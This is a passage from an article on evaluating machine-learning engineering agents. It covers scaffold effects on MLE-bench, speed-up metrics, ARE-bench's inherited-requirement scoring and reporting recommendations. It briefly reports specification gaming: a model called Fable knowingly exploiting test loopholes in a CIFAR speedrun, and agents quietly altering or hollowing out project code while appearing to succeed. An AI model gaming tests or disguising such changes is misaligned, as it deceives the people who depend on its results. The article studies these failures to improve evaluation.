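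Even results from the same benchmark may come from different versions of the task files. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four MLE-bench competitions before comparing scaffolds on them. In three, the files given to the agent revealed the test answers. One folder, for example, contained the outlines of the kidney structures that the agent was supposed to find. In the fourth, the files left out the three-dimensional shapes of the test molecules, which Kaggle had given to the original contestants. The official version still has these faults, so medals on these competitions may not be comparable across papers.

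### How much the scaffold can change a result

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the effect of one of these confounding conditions, the scaffold. They ran five scaffolds on 30 MLE-bench competitions and gave each run the same language model, 24 hours, one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory. Their own scaffold, Malena, is a single long session with basic tools for files and commands, plus a few for registering submissions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. The other four add structures such as a tree of candidate programs or a coordinator that directs several agents.

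The table gives the share of attempts that won a medal. A dash means that the researchers did not report that combination.

| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% | 62.5% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Arbor | 60.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | – |
| AiScientist | 52.2% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4% | 34.4% | – |

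Switching scaffolds changed GLM 5.2's medal rate by 38 percentage points. Suppose one study had GLM 5.2 build from scratch with ScienceFlow, and another gave it starting code and used Malena. Their medal rates could differ by 38 points even if the starting code had no effect.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the model. With Kimi K3, the four scaffolds were within 10 points of one another. MLEvolve had the lowest medal rate with Kimi K3 and the highest with Gemma 4 31B, the smallest of the four models, although the differences with Gemma are small enough to be due to chance. Readers therefore can't remove the scaffold's influence from a published score by applying a fixed correction.

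Part of the gap comes from how each system picks its final submission. The rates above count the submission with the best validation score. When the researchers instead counted the submission with the best test score, ScienceFlow's rate with GLM 5.2 rose from 24.4% to 40.0%, while Malena's rose only from 62.5% to 65.0%. This reduced the gap from 38 percentage points to 25. Two papers that use different selection rules can therefore report different results even if their agents wrote the same programs.

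A single setting can matter as much as the scaffold. On ten of the competitions, MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash had a medal rate of 0% when the model reasoned at maximum length and 25% when it reasoned at medium length. The longer reasoning took so much time that the agent finished about 19 programs per run instead of 63. The researchers used the medium setting for their comparison, which was fair to MLEvolve, but leaving every model at its maximum would have made the scaffold look much worse.

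Malena's developers ran this comparison, so they may have tuned their own system more carefully than the others. They did fix bugs in the competing scaffolds and test alternative settings for three of them, which reduces the concern. Even so, the results differ sharply from what other teams have reported. ScienceFlow's developers reported a medal rate of 70.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 75 competitions in the benchmark, using up to two GPUs. Brilliantov and colleagues measured 34.4% for ScienceFlow with the same model, but they used 30 competitions with a different mix of difficulty, repaired four of them and allowed one GPU. Nobody has tested which of these changes accounts for the difference of about 36 points.

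### Speed-ups over slow and fast programs

Some improvement tasks ask the agent to make a training program faster, and the usual measure is the old running time divided by the new one. On the RE-Bench fine-tuning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time from 300 seconds to 47, a speed-up of 6.4. But the human reference solution takes 94 seconds, so the speed-up has two factors:

$$\frac{300}{47} = \frac{300}{94} \times \frac{94}{47} \approx 3.2 \times 2.0.$$

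The first factor measures how much slower the supplied script was than a good human solution, and the second measures how much faster the agent's program was than that solution. If the benchmark had supplied the human solution as the starting code, the same final program would have had a speed-up of 2.0.

Starting from a record-setting program leaves far less room for improvement. In the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers gave several models 100 million tokens to improve the fastest known program for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no progress. Fable, a newer Claude model, cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by training on smaller versions of the images. The speed-up was only 1.08 times, but people had already worked hard to lower the record it beat. Fable also exploited loopholes in the test, sometimes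 knowingly, and the researchers had to regrade its solution by hand to find how much of its apparent gain was real.

If one agent achieves a speed-up of 6.4 on one task and another agent achieves 1.08 on a different task, we can't tell from those figures which agent is the better engineer. A speed-up is much easier to interpret if the paper also gives the running times in seconds and the time of a strong human solution on the same hardware.

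### Which setting is closer to real work

Improving a baseline and building from scratch resemble different parts of an engineer's job. Engineers spend much of their time on code that somebody else has written, which is a reason to test agents on improving a baseline. But a company with a new dataset may have no program to start from, and it would have little use for an agent that can only improve existing code.

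The baselines in most benchmarks are also cleaner than the code that people inherit at work. In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve the mess. They recruited researchers who used AI agents in their own projects and collected the full record and all the files from each session. For each task, they took a real request from the middle of a session, restored the files to their state at that moment, and gave a new agent the request with a summary of earlier decisions that still applied. The 75 tasks average 41 files each, including old drafts, files with misleading names and the remains of failed attempts. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an earlier agent had written some of the files.

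A checklist of about 16 items determines whether the agent has done what the researcher needed. GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of seven models, passed every item in 66.2% of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 56.9%, and the other five in 26% to 40%. Most failed runs missed only a few items, since even the weakest model passed about 80% of the items on average.

Many agents completed the request but broke something the project depended on. In one task, the agent had to repair a training program for a model called CylindFormer. Two attempts got training to run again. One passed all 20 checks, while the other passed 16 because it had changed how the program handled coordinates, labels and part of the training objective, contrary to the paper the project was based on. In a third attempt, the agent kept the name of the model's main component but replaced its contents with a much simpler calculation. On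 a benchmark that scores only final accuracy, any of these changes would count as an improvement if accuracy rose.

Lin and colleagues measured how often this happens by scoring the same work twice. The first score covered only the requested output and general professional standards, and the second also covered the requirements inherited from earlier decisions and existing files.

| Model | Passed the request and general standards | Also passed the inherited requirements |
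|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

The size of the drop is less informative than the difference between the models, because adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can only lower the pass rate. All three models look equally good on the first score, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads Kimi-K3 by almost 12 points on the second. An ordinary improving benchmark, which requires only a better number, would probably miss this difference.

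The study also bears on the argument that starting code spares agents the least interesting work. Averaged over the seven models, agents passed all the items on data and software setup in 86% of cases, compared with 59% for experimental design and 57% for running experiments. These rates aren't directly comparable, because setup averages about two items per task, while the other two stages average five to seven. If the items were independent, the pass rates per item would be roughly 94%, 92% and 90%, a much smaller difference. The higher rate for setup is therefore only limited evidence that a supplied data loader now removes the easiest part of the job.

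ARE-bench has limits as a measure of machine-learning engineering. It also covers literature surveys and paper writing, and only 8 of its 75 tasks use a GPU. Another model, GLM-5.3, judges the checklists. Lin and colleagues chose requests from sessions already under way, so we can't use the tasks to estimate how often real projects begin with an empty folder.

Someone deciding whether to use an agent should look at results from the setting closest to the planned job. A team that wants to improve an existing system should look for evaluations on unfamiliar repositories that also check whether the agent preserves what the team relies on. From-scratch results are more relevant to a team that regularly receives new datasets. A high score in one setting is weak evidence about performance in the other.

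### Comparisons that hold up

Two kinds of comparison are sound. One changes the starting code while keeping the agent and task fixed, and so measures the effect of the code. The other changes the agent while keeping the whole task package fixed, and so measures differences between agents under those conditions.

Brilliantov and colleagues ran a small experiment of the first kind on 29 MLE-bench competitions with GLM 5.2. In one group, the agent made several independent attempts, each from an empty folder. In the other, it first built a simple working baseline with a careful validation method, and every later attempt started from that code. Both groups had 12 hours in total. The researchers scored each result by the percentage of human competitors it beat.

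| Starting point for each attempt | Submission chosen by validation score | Best submission by test score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| The agent's own baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared baseline made the agent better at recognising its best attempts, probably because all the attempts used the same validation method and their scores were comparable. But those best attempts scored almost five percentile points lower. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the difference between the chosen submissions could be due to chance. The lower scores of the best attempts fit the idea that starting code narrows what an agent tries, although building the baseline also used up some of the 12 hours. The agent wrote the baseline itself, so the experiment doesn't show how a baseline with expert knowledge would affect the results.

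Comparisons of the second kind also require equal numbers of attempts, or at least average results instead of best ones. *AIRA_2* (Hambardzumyan et al., 2026) compares its agent with earlier ones on AIRS-Bench. On a task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, an earlier agent's best run had an accuracy of 0.915, slightly above the new agent's best of 0.913. But the earlier agent had ten runs and the new one had four. The earlier agent's average accuracy was 0.694 and the new agent's was 0.909, so the new agent was far more reliable.

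Rankings from one package may also not carry over to another. Agent A may beat agent B when both improve the forest script but lose when both start with three empty functions. The software agents changed places in the ranking when they inherited a failed attempt, which is a reason not to assume that the order is stable.

Comparing different agents on different benchmarks provides the weakest evidence. It can show that an agent has achieved a particular result, such as beating a published method, but not which agent is better or how much the starting code helped.

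### What a paper should report

A reader can judge most comparisons if the paper includes the following:

- **The starting files.** The paper should list every file in the agent's folder, state which ones the agent may edit, and publish the exact version of the task package, including any repairs. It should also disclose code in the prompt and anything the agent kept from earlier runs.
- **The baseline, rerun.** The paper should give the average and spread of several runs of the unchanged code under the agent's own conditions.
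- **Absolute scores.** Accuracies, errors or running times for each task let a reader recalculate the results with a different baseline or scoring rule. Percentage gains alone do not.
- **The valid submission rate.** A paper should give this rate for each task, along with the average score of the valid runs.
- **The agent's conditions.** These include the model and its reasoning setting, the scaffold, the time and hardware, the rules on weights and the internet, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the final submission.
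- **Results split by type of starting code.** One average over tasks with and without a working baseline can hide opposite strengths.

The 2023 version of *MLAgentBench*, for example, has nine scored tasks that come with working code and four that don't. Suppose one agent succeeds in 60% of its runs on the first group and 10% on the second, while another succeeds in 40% and 55%. Both average 44.6% over the 13 tasks, but the first agent would be a poor choice for a new problem with no working code.

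A short table could give readers most of what they need for the forest task. The numbers below are invented, except for the average accuracy of the unchanged script.

| | Valid runs | Mean accuracy of valid runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged `train.py` | 10 of 10 | 0.806 | 0.003 |
| Agent, starting with `train.py` | 20 of 20 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Same agent, starting with three empty functions | 14 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

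A reader could see that the script made this agent more reliable without making its finished models more accurate, which would not be clear if the paper reported only a 17% gain over the baseline.
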